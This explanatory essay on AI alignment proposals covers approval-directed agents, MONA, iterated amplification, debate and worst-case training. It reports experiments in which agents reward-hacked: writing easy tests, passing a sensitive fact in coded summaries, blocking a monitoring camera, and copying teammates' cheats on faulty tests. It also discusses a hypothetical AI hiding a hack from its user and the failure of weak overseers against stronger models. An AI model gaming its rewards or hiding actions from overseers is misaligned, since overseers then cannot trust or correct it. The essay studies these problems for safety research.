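Christiano said he could see why an imitation learner would be at a disadvantage by default, but not why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage against one trained by reinforcement learning. Ideally, developers would prepare the training data in advance, so that the agent could operate without consulting anyone. He thought this was at least plausible, but was not sure it was necessary if people could tolerate a very modest overhead from oversight, of under 1%.

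That answers the part of Dai's concern about speed, but not the greenhouse problem, in which the overseer would withhold approval no matter how quickly the agent could predict her answer. Christiano later admitted that approval is not competitive by default, which brought him closer to Dai on this point.

They also disagreed about how long the arrangement had to last. Christiano thought a weakness that mattered only after a long time would be a "slow-burning problem" that a superintelligent civilisation could deal with at leisure. By waiting, people would lose little except the option of giving up the technology or seriously slowing it down, and he thought neither looked attractive or feasible.

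Dai asked how soon such a civilisation would face choices in which a philosophical mistake would do great harm. Christiano's best guess, which he called pretty wild, was that it could first do as much thinking as present-day humanity would do in many centuries. Fast AI could do that thinking in much less calendar time. He also estimated that 200 years of such thinking would bring five to ten more doublings of the economy. He accepted that technological change might eventually make philosophical errors catastrophic.

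Dai thought philosophical errors might already be doing great harm. He mentioned nuclear arsenals, which governments may have built partly because they misjudged how much distant strangers and future people matter. He also asked whether new technology would let one group change the future on its own, for example by winning a decisive war. Christiano replied that philosophical error contributes relatively little to that kind of danger, and that controlling AI was more urgent.

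Dai's alternative was an AI that could correct its own philosophical errors, as people do. Such an AI would not depend on human judgment, but he considered it a long shot too.

### Making approval cheap

Even if the overseer has perfect judgment, consulting them may take too much human effort. If the agent asked a person before every longer-term decision, that effort would multiply as it does for the genie, so Christiano wanted the agent to predict most of the answers.

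He wrote in *ai control on cheap*, an undated post, that oversight would add no work during normal operation, because developers would use the overseer's ratings only as training data. The grower might spend hours rating one decision about the heating, but the trained agent would make later decisions immediately.

Training on ratings also has to lead to the right behaviour. Let A(a) be the overseer's rating of action a, V(a) its real value to the user, and E the evidence the agent has. Christiano's condition was

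𝔼[A(a) | E] = 𝔼[V(a) | E]

for every action and any evidence. In words, nothing the agent knows should let it predict that the rating is too high or too low. If this holds, an agent that maximises A does exactly what it would do if it cared about V. The greenhouse fails the test, because the agent has evidence that chilling is better than the grower's rating implies. Christiano hoped to satisfy the condition by giving the overseer far more resources than the agent. She might spend several hours on a decision the agent made in a minute, and put hundreds of questions to assistants as capable as the agent itself.

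Nobody could afford that for every training example. Christiano's method was to combine the careful rating A with a cheap reward R, such as the money the agent earned:

1. The agent receives R in every trial.
2. In a small fraction ε of trials, chosen at random, the overseer also works out A.
3. In those trials, the agent receives an additional reward of (A − R)/ε.

On average, the agent then receives

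R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A.

Suppose the easily computed reward for some action is 0.9, the careful rating is 0.8 and the overseer checks 1% of trials. The agent gets 0.9 in 99 trials out of 100 and −9.1 in the other. Its average reward is therefore 0.8, the same as if the overseer had carefully rated every trial.

The method makes the reward signal noisier. In this example, the reward has a standard deviation of about 1, ten times the gap between the two ratings. With a gap of only 0.01, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.1. So the method works best when the easily obtained reward, R, is already close to the careful one, A. Christiano suggested training a model to predict A and using its prediction in place of R. The fraction of trials that need checking would then roughly equal the model's typical error.

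Under the generous oversight he had in mind, one careful rating might cost as much as 200 trials. Keeping the overhead to 1% would then mean checking one trial in 20,000, and by his rule the model's typical error would have to be about 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be hard to achieve for a model that predicts human judgment. Developers could accept more noise and train for longer, but that also costs money.

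Rare checks also take time to catch a trick that earns a high proxy reward but deserves a rating of zero from the overseer. At one check in 20,000, the agent will use the trick about 20,000 times before the overseer first sees it. That may be acceptable for a minor fault in a simulation, but not for a trick that does lasting damage the first time it is used. Christiano acknowledged that the need to handle adversarial errors set the technical lower limit on how often to consult the overseer.

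*Efficient feedback* proposes active learning, in which the system asks for human judgments where they are likely to be most informative, and semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Both were standard research problems in machine learning. In *ai control on cheap*, Christiano argued that the number of ratings needed should depend on how complicated people's preferences are, not on how difficult the task is. An AI that designs bridges needs a lot of engineering knowledge, but it can learn that from data other than ratings.

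An early experiment supported his optimism. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's comparisons of short video clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some new behaviours. But the clips were so easy to judge that anyone could rate them quickly and probably accurately.

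### How much slowdown is too much?

Christiano gave several figures for the cost that safe AI could bear, and they are easier to reconcile side by side:

| Cost | What he thought of it |
|---|---|
| Under 1% extra | A tolerable overhead for oversight |
| 10% extra, or perhaps double | Society could probably cope |
| Ten times slower | Almost certainly fatal to the plan |
| A million times slower | Out of the question |

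He aimed for almost no overhead because he thought designs with apparently minor inefficiencies often turn out to be completely impractical. He did think society could coordinate well enough to accept more overhead.

These figures are for the computation used by the whole system. An overseer can use ten times as much computation per run as the agent without making training ten times slower, if developers consult it rarely. Christiano said they would have to consult it less than a tenth as often as they ran the agent. He also suggested that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well it worked.

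A commenter pointed out that seeking approval also takes more computation. An AI with a simple reward can learn to predict that reward accurately and search for actions that earn it. An AI that seeks careful approval has to predict a complicated person, perhaps with all her assistants. If each prediction takes ten times as much computing, the agent can consider only a tenth as many plans in the same time. It may also have less of its network left for finding good plans. Consulting the overseer only rarely doesn't solve this problem, because the agent still has to predict her approval each time it uses that prediction to choose an action. Training might instead give the agent habits that earn approval without a separate prediction each time, but then it no longer follows the 2014 rule exactly.

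### Rewarding foresight

In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the closest direct test of the approval idea. Their method is called MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for the rewards that follow it,

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

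rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ).

Here A is how promising the overseer considers action aₜ in situation sₜ, given its likely long-term effects. The agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the overseer to look further. If a plan needs an odd first step whose benefit appears five steps later, the agent has a reason to take that step only if the overseer can foresee the benefit.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In each, the agent could earn a high reward over several steps without doing what the designers wanted.

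- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned a reward if it passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, the tests earned credit only for their apparent quality, and the model went on writing useful ones.
- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary. The reward for decisions was biased by a sensitive fact about the applicant, which the summary was not supposed to reveal. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the fact along in coded form. Under MONA, the summary earned nothing from the later decision, so the model had no reason to hide anything in it.
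- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could earn more by blocking the camera and then pushing in extra boxes. Ordinary training found this trick, and MONA did the intended job.

MONA used no more information than ordinary training, and its overseer didn't have to be able to recognise the cheating. In the coding task, the overseer only had to judge whether the tests looked good, without working out how easy tests might later help a bad program. This strongly supports Christiano's claim that judging actions by foresight removes some incentives to manipulate the judge.

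The agents trained with MONA earned less of the flawed reward but did more of what the designers wanted. The experiments therefore show little competitive disadvantage, though they were not well suited to finding one, because the long plans that MONA blocked were cheats. In the greenhouse example, the plan that the overseer can't foresee is a good one, and MONA would block it just as reliably. How much an agent loses this way depends on how many good plans the overseer fails to recognise, and small artificial tasks can't measure that.

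The overseer could reduce the loss by approving of actions that turned out well in the past. This brings back the dilemma from Christiano's discussion of informed oversight, because actions that exploited flaws in the reward also appear to have turned out well. MONA also does not prevent cheats that take only one step, such as an answer that flatters the user.

### Concepts the overseer doesn't have

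Steven Byrnes revisited the idea of agents held to their overseer's approval in March 2026. He didn't believe that Christiano's methods for building such agents, which rely on repeatedly copying people who have AI help, would ever produce very powerful AI. But he thought the idea might be worth keeping without those methods.

Byrnes modeled this kind of approval on human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he doesn't trick Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick might please Hugh later, but while Alex is deciding whether to try it, he imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes concluded that approval of this kind can coexist with high intelligence, because it already does in people.

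He then raised two difficulties, which he credited to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An AI would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to judge, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer. Nobody knows what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the overseer's.

The other difficulty is about capability. An overseer imagined inside the AI's planning has only the knowledge of the person it is modelled on, and it can't look at results as a real overseer can. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The imagined overseer can't evaluate this plan, because the real one doesn't know what the words mean. This is a more severe version of the greenhouse problem, in which the grower at least understands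 what chilling a plant involves, even if she can't see why it helps.

A commenter replied that the AI didn't start with the concept either. It must have built it from other concepts, some of which should be closer to ones that people understand. Developers could reward the AI for explanations that the simulated person can follow, and the person could reject the plan if no explanation worked. That might allow the person to approve many new ideas, though explaining them would take time. It wouldn't help with a plan that the AI had found by trial and error and couldn't explain to itself.

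Byrnes did not claim to have a solution, and he was interested in a narrower use of approval than supervision. A physicist may take pride in behaving in ways a childhood hero would approve of, even if the hero knows nothing about physics. Approval might similarly govern an AI's honesty but not its technical choices. This would avoid much of the loss of ability, but the imagined overseer would no longer check whether the AI's technical plans were safe.

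In a comment on Byrnes's argument, Dai asked whether people have the same limit. He wondered whether this was why the smartest people, such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao, go into mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Work in philosophy and long-term strategy is much harder for others to judge. If the need for approval steers talented people away from those fields, the human example is not evidence that the problem can be solved.

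Byrnes thought this was a separate issue and that people like Tao probably just enjoy thinking about numbers. Dai also saw no feedback that would correct an imagined overseer who approved of the wrong things. Byrnes replied that some people stick to their self-image even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. This shows the motive can be strong, but it doesn't answer Dai's question about what happens when it is mistaken.

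Dai's examples suggest that an agent held to its overseer's approval should fall furthest behind one trained on results in fields where results are easy to measure but hard to explain, such as drug discovery or trading. Training on results gives little advantage in philosophy, because nobody has a measure of results to train on. The gap should also be small in mathematics, because an overseer with a proof checker can judge nearly everything.

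### What developers chose

Developers took up training on human approval first. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported training versions of GPT-3 on ratings from about 40 contractors. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, reinforcement learning on ratings took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

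Similar training soon became standard for chatbots. Approval turned out to be cheap to collect, and training on it made the product much more attractive to customers, whereas Dai had feared it would be a handicap. But these were quick ratings of short answers. Christiano wanted hours of assisted deliberation for each judgment, and the low cost of quick ratings is little evidence of what that would cost.

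Some evidence suggested that judging each step could work even better than judging results. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models to grade solutions to competition mathematics problems. One learned from people's labels on individual steps and the other from whether the final answers were correct. Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each problem, the model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other. But the step labels took a lot of human work, since people had to provide about 800,000 of them.

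Developers then turned increasingly to rewards that a program can check. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a language model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, with rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format. The model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from about 16% to more than 70% without anyone rating its reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned graders at this stage because it found that the model could exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them took extra resources.

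Both reasons concern the cost and reliability of approval. Neither shows that a careful overseer would have rejected the methods the model discovered. A mathematician with enough time could have judged most of those solutions, and the checking program automated a small part of that work at almost no cost. The move to checked results is therefore good evidence that training on approval does worse when a reliable automatic test exists, but weak evidence for the deeper objection that AI trained on results will find valuable plans no overseer could recognise.

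Testing that objection requires a field where good plans look bad until they succeed. Running a business might qualify, since a developer could reward an AI for a company's profits without anyone approving its decisions. But profits can take years to arrive and depend heavily on luck. An overseer's forecast is available immediately, which matters because training needs very many examples. In such fields, approval could remain competitive for some time even if the overseer is often wrong.

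## Does combining many safe agents give a safe whole?

The grower in the previous section can judge her agent's plans only if she knows what it knows. Christiano proposed to give her that knowledge through iterated amplification, a form of bootstrapping in which each new AI learns to do alone what a person and many copies of the current AI can do as a team. The whole team acts as the overseer, and it should always be somewhat more capable than the agent it is training. This helps only if the team can be trusted, and critics doubted that trustworthy members were enough to guarantee a trustworthy team.

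### From one helper to a very large team

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. One person can't judge them well, and an AI can't learn much from results that take ten years to arrive. Iterated amplification would build up to the question in rounds:

1. A person answers questions that are easy enough to answer alone, such as whether a bus route passes the hospital. Developers train a first AI to give the same answers.
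2. The person takes a harder question, such as which design serves hospital patients better, and splits it up. Copies of the first AI answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. This is the amplification step.
3. Developers train a second AI to give the team's final answer directly, without splitting the question. This is distillation.
4. The person takes a still harder question, with copies of the second AI as helpers, and the process repeats.

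Suppose the person always has two helpers. The first AI copies one person, the second copies a team of three, and the AI from round n copies a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After 20 rounds, that is about a million people. Nobody has to assemble them, because each round needs only one person and two copies of the latest model. The finished AI is a single model that answers directly, so most of the extra work happens in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore assesses two things separately: whether a scheme is competitive to train, and whether the resulting AI performs competitively.

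The ideal limit of this process is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In HCH, a person has, say, a day to answer a question and can pass any part of it to someone else, who also has a day and can pass parts on in turn, without end. If every copy were perfect, repeated amplification and distillation would approach the behaviour of HCH. Critics could therefore doubt that HCH would be wise and safe, or that training would produce anything close to it.

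The case for safety is an induction, an argument that starts from one safe case and shows that each round preserves safety:

aligned Aₙ → aligned team of H and copies of Aₙ → aligned Aₙ₊₁

As before, H is the person and Aₙ is the AI from round n. "Aligned" means trying to do what the person wants, so an aligned agent can still make mistakes. Amplification could break the first arrow, and distillation could break the second. As with all bootstrapping, each round must also gain more ability than the copying loses, but the team needn't be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that ten agents who together do 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. The scheme also assumes that some people could solve any problem given unlimited time, memory and helpers.

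### Good workers in a bad organisation

Yudkowsky's main objection in 2018 was to the first arrow. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Yudkowsky concluded instead that a system can understand things its parts don't. He added that the man can't use the room to order the food he likes. The man's tastes don't affect the messages, and his morals wouldn't either.

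Christiano once told Yudkowsky that a large team, before distillation, might consist of people who each lived for a single day and passed messages around, with nobody having the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and had the impression that Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps fair.

In the transit example, one worker might list the buildings that block a route, another rank them by demolition cost, and a third schedule the work. All three could be kind people without any of them asking whether one of the buildings was a hospital. Yudkowsky wanted to know what extra assumption would make a system of good workers good as a whole.

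Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned through "specific optimization pressures", meaning that something in it searches for results its users wouldn't want. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. He wasn't relying on the general principle that good parts make a good whole. By this standard, demolishing the hospital would be a terrible mistake, but it wouldn't mean the organisation was working against its users, who could still complain and change the plan.

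In his reply, Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's premise. He wrote in another discussion that year that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". For the induction to work, someone must therefore identify which ways of combining agents can make the whole unaligned, and show that a team can be capable without using them.

### Inventing mathematics one day at a time

Yudkowsky also doubted that the team would be capable enough. He imagined workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then disappear. He asked how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks.

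The Hessian is a table of how the slope of a network's error changes as its weights change. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses this information without writing out the table. Yudkowsky chose it as an example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let a beginner use it in a design. People can get some idea of a second derivative from acceleration, but a worker who knows no calculus can't use a note about the Hessian and would run out of time before learning enough to understand it.

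He thought such a team could succeed only if its workers carried out the steps of a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The program would do the thinking, and the workers' good intentions would have no influence on it. He wasn't sure a team of people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Christiano responded by proposing to run the experiment with a different task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought teams could do things that seemed even harder to him, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would consider harder, so he couldn't choose a fair test.

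AI can now do original mathematics, but this doesn't settle the argument, because the models that do it aren't limited to what a beginner can learn in a day. A leading model has already been trained on calculus when it receives its part of a problem. Yudkowsky's example is still a challenge where the team needs a concept that none of its members has. Byrnes later doubted that a fixed language model could handle this same case.

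### Go has a winner

Christiano often compared his scheme to AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program. He explained the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted on 19 October 2017. The program's network suggests moves, and a search of 1,600 steps amplifies the network by using those suggestions to choose a better move. Developers then distil the search by training the network to predict its choice, which makes the next search better.

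Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero stays on course because winning at Go is a precise measure of success that comes from outside the program. He asked Christiano to imagine a network that has no such measure, but whose moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer. In his example, developers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, let the second network run for 200 more, and train a third to copy the result. Unless the original network could keep improving by itself, nothing would make its successors better at Go, and nothing inside the process would reveal that they had stopped improving.

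Amplification works only if the agent being amplified would become very capable given unlimited time. Christiano agreed that it can't do better than a person thinking for as long as they like, but he thought this was enough, because people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But the plan he had heard gave each worker only one day, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month.

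Christiano conceded part of the point in the comments on his AlphaGo Zero post. Charlie Steiner had commented that a game of Go produces a winner even if both players move at random, so the program always has something to learn from. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable.

This difference matters most for questions like the transit one, which have no winner. If the person tends to trust confident answers, each round would train helpers that sound more confident, and the person would trust them more. No score would show that the designs were getting worse.

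### Which questions are safe to ask

A large enough team could also build a dangerous search by accident. Yudkowsky imagined a team that tried many candidate answers and kept whichever its members approved of most. He thought this search would be cleverer than the members and expected it to find answers that fooled them. Christiano agreed that this would mean going "back to square one". He thought his underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he hoped to find simple tasks that would test this.

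Whether a hard problem can be split into steps the agents understand affects the group's safety as well as its ability. If it can, the agents can apply their own judgment at each step. If it can't, they can make progress only by searching for something that works without knowing why, and their values no longer control what the search finds.

Christiano described two ways for a team of well-meaning members to go wrong. Ideas that tend to be repeated could spread from member to member and begin to direct what the team does. Or the members could start a dangerous search by asking questions that seem innocent, such as what the user wants and then what behaviour would be best according to those values. In asking the second question, they would be treating a rough description of the user as exact. The best plan by that description might include keeping the user uninformed, because an informed user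 would correct the description.

In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a post by Wei Dai, Christiano recommended asking what to do *given* a best guess about the user's values. This leaves room to check the guess. Similarly, a member that asks for the fastest way to make the user toast should ask for the drawbacks of each method at the same time. Christiano admitted that sensible people wouldn't avoid every such mistake. They would need a theory of which kinds of search cause trouble, and he didn't have one.

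### The copy has to be safe too

Even if the team is trustworthy, the AI that learns to copy it may not be. This is the X-and-only-X problem again, because developers can more easily check that the new AI gives the team's answers than that it has no other aim. Christiano proposed two remedies, informed oversight and training for worst-case performance, and the induction needs both.

For informed oversight, Christiano suggested training a second model that shares the AI's weights and explains the AI's actions to the overseer. Amplification is meant to make the overseer more intelligent than the AI by using a team that includes many copies of the previous AI. For worst-case training, developers would search for inputs that make the AI behave badly, and could also study its internal workings.

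The team relies on trustworthy helpers to check the new AI, and those helpers are trustworthy because an earlier team checked them. If an AI with a hidden aim passes one check, it becomes a helper in every later check.

Ofer, a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, thought safe distillation was the hardest part of the plan and doubted that it could be competitive. Assuming that distillation used only supervised learning and whatever made it safe, he gave a 5% chance that a company building its first generally intelligent AI this way would need at most twice as long as if it ignored safety. He gave a 30% chance that it would need at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would need at most a hundred times as long. Christiano had written in 2017 that there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as good as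 the best of their kind. Neither could measure these chances, so the figures mostly show how much informed people disagreed.

The risk also depends on how developers carry out distillation. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI rated several schemes by how likely the main AI is to exploit the helpers that train or check it. An AI that only imitates an amplified team would be very capable of exploiting them but would have little incentive to, and FAR AI rated the overall risk as medium. It rated the risk as high for methods that reward the AI for satisfying its helpers. These ratings are subjective, but they suggest that imitation is safer. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead train the AI on a reward learned from the team.

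Worst-case training has had at least one direct test. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to make a language model that would never introduce an injury when continuing fan fiction. Ziegler explained in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI might cause. The researchers trained a filter on failures that people had deliberately searched for. Afterwards, people using a search tool needed about 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. This is progress, but the induction needs much more than a doubling, because an amplified team may call its helpers millions of times.

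### Ten thousand chances to fail

Suppose an agent behaves well in all but one of every 10,000 calls, a team makes 10,000 calls to answer a question, and one bad call is enough to ruin the answer. If the failures are independent, the chance that every call goes well is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

The failure rate grows in the same way over several rounds. If each round's team makes ten calls to the previous AI, and each copy reproduces its team's failures, the rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then 63% after four rounds.

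Christiano recognised this problem in 2016 and proposed a form of redundancy. In the simplest version, three copies make each decision and the majority wins. A bad decision then requires at least two copies to fail together, which happens about three times in 100 million decisions if they fail independently. The table shows the chance that all 10,000 decisions go well, assuming copies that fail together choose the same bad answer.

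| How the team makes each decision | Chance that all 10,000 go well |
|---|---|
| One copy decides | 37% |
| Three copies vote and fail independently | 99.97% |
| Three copies vote and share one failure in ten | 90% |
| Three copies vote and share every failure | 37% |

Voting is harder when a question has many good answers. Christiano suggested having three copies discuss the question, each propose an action, and vote for all the proposals they approve of. This works if well-behaved copies can recognise good proposals. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which is which, voting won't reduce the 1% failure rate. Voting also fails if the rogue copy is much more intelligent than the others and can argue them out of the right answer.

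Redundancy has worked very well on simple tasks. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes MAKER, a system that completed a million steps without an error by having independent samples from a language model vote. Without voting, a model that failed once in 10,000 steps would have a chance below 10⁻⁴³ of doing this. But a program could verify MAKER's steps, and no program can verify the answers to most questions about a transit system. The article argues that less reliable checks can also work if they accept good answers more often than bad ones and don't all make the same mistakes. According to the article, the second condition is harder to meet when language models do the checking.

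The helpers in an amplified team are copies of one model, so they can all fail on the same input. Christiano gave the example of a clever argument that would persuade a copy of himself to sabotage the group. Showing it to ten copies wouldn't help, because it would persuade all ten. He called such an input an attack, and hoped to defeat attacks by splitting questions into parts too simple to contain one.

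To make this precise, he imagined a procedure that generates random questions, and measured a question's complexity by how unlikely the procedure was to produce it. Ten people could check about two million random questions a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would include none that could corrupt a careful overseer, but fairly unsafe assuming the same about 10³⁰ questions. The scheme works if the team can answer any question using only questions whose complexity is within the safe range.

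### What the small parts leave out

Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that splitting work into parts small enough to be safe would lose too much of what a person knows. For example, a person who speaks French and English can translate a sentence, but can't explain most of the knowledge that makes this possible, and can use it only by reading the sentence as a whole. A team whose members each see a few words can't use that knowledge, and may have to look the words up in a dictionary. Christiano had already accepted this loss, writing that his method replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only roughly the billion most common questions.

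Dai thought the team might also lose its corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano called an AI corrigible if it helps people, among other things, to correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. A good assistant does this by understanding the user, working out what a request means, and balancing it against the user's other wishes. Most people couldn't write down how they do this. Dai expected team members who saw only fragments to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities.

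The team might learn these skills from books or by talking to people. Dai answered that the same problem would then arise in the learning. If the AI learns from people in large chunks, it may corrupt them and then learn from what they say afterwards, but if it learns in small chunks, it loses the same information as before.

Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make some money and hacks into a bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable AI could probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew Dai would stop it. Christiano thought developers had a better chance of reliably preventing that, since an AI has to act deliberately to hide something from its user. His plan was to exclude such behaviour first and let the team's understanding of people improve over later rounds.

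Dai then asked why the system needed people at all. If the questions they answer are too simple to draw on their own judgment, he argued, they are "human transistors", and developers could write a program instead. Christiano replied that the program might be impossibly slow, and that amplification could turn it into a fast model. He also thought that people answering even simple questions would draw on more than anyone could write down as rules.

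Dai eventually decided he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and he added a note to the post. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Christiano also agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or had a training method that would ensure it.

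Part of Dai's objection doesn't depend on the definition. An AI that wants to help but understands people much less well than a human assistant does will either refuse many requests or make many more mistakes. Christiano doubted that his AI would still understand people so poorly by the time it reached human level in other ways. Language models are evidence for his view, because they learn a great deal about people and about French from ordinary text, before anyone splits up a task. But a helper with that much knowledge is no longer the simple overseer whose possible questions developers could test. People regularly find prompts that make language models ignore their rules, and a team of such models would share this vulnerability.

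### Five problems without an answer key

Christiano and colleagues (with Shlegeris and Amodei) ran the first experiments on amplification in 2018, partly to find out whether training would remain stable without an outside measure of success. They trained a small transformer on five kinds of problem:

- finding where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle;
- working out the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another;
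- adding up all the values in a table that match a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links;
- finding the label that belongs to a point's group, when the points form several separate groups.

The model never received the correct answers as training data. A short program took the place of the person and split each question into easier ones. For example, to find where a card ends up after 40 shuffles, the program queries the model for its position after 20, then for where a card in that position would be after another 20. The model's first answers were random. But the program could work out two or three shuffles without the model's help, so the model learned those first, and the program and model together could then answer questions about slightly longer sequences.

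The model learned all five tasks. Amplification took slightly more training steps than ordinary training on the correct answers, and about twice as much computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If this holds for harder problems, a small amount of human work could be enough to train a model on them.

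The results count against the idea that training must drift when nobody scores the final answers. But the program always split questions sensibly, and the team received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle moves a card, so every longer answer was built on facts that couldn't drift. Real questions about transit often have no such facts to build on, and a real person may split them badly. The researchers acknowledged that their experiments showed nothing about whether people can break up interesting tasks. They didn't test alignment either, since a model that answers questions about shuffles has little opportunity to work against anyone.

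### Books, arguments and stronger opponents

In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used the idea on a task that people care about. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, until one was left. People could judge each step without reading the book. The best model sometimes produced a sensible summary, but only about 5% of its summaries scored 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people. Many read like lists of events. Dai's argument gives reason to expect this kind of failure, because a detail that looks minor in one chapter may turn out to be central to the book. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so this task no longer needs to be split up.

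But splitting a question into parts can make a model's reasoning easier to check. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that when a model answered subquestions in separate contexts, its final answer depended more on the reasoning it had written down. It was somewhat less accurate than when it reasoned through the whole question at once. An overseer who needs to see why an AI gave an answer might accept that loss, but a developer facing competition might be less willing to give up accuracy.

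Debate is a related method in which two AIs argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The debaters answer subquestions themselves, each trying to win, whereas amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year. It worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

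In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano found a deeper problem with debate. A dishonest debater can give a 100-step argument with one wrong step that no one can identify. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the mistake, and a judge who checks one step at random will pick a sound one 99% of the time. Amplification has the same problem, since a team that checks each part separately may approve them all. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which one AI estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that this helps under certain assumptions, including that the argument's conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in those estimates.

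In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the induction more directly by having weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger player in chess scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. The estimate was about 52% for debate, but only 9% to 14% for the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in code. A chain of overseers can use smaller gaps in strength, but it then needs more steps, and oversight can fail at each one.

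Developers might also combine several weak overseers. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) pooled weak models' predictions for each word fragment and used the result to train a stronger model. The stronger model did better than with previous methods, including on kinds of data the weak models hadn't learned from. This supports the idea that a group can teach better than its members, but the researchers measured accuracy and didn't look for hidden aims.

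### Cheating that spreads

By 2026 developers were running large teams of AI agents on real work, which made it possible to study how bad behaviour spreads through a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to write code that merely gave the answer a test expected, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. In some experiments they could also read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected.

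Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of its results:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% |
| No cheat on an earlier problem | 32% |

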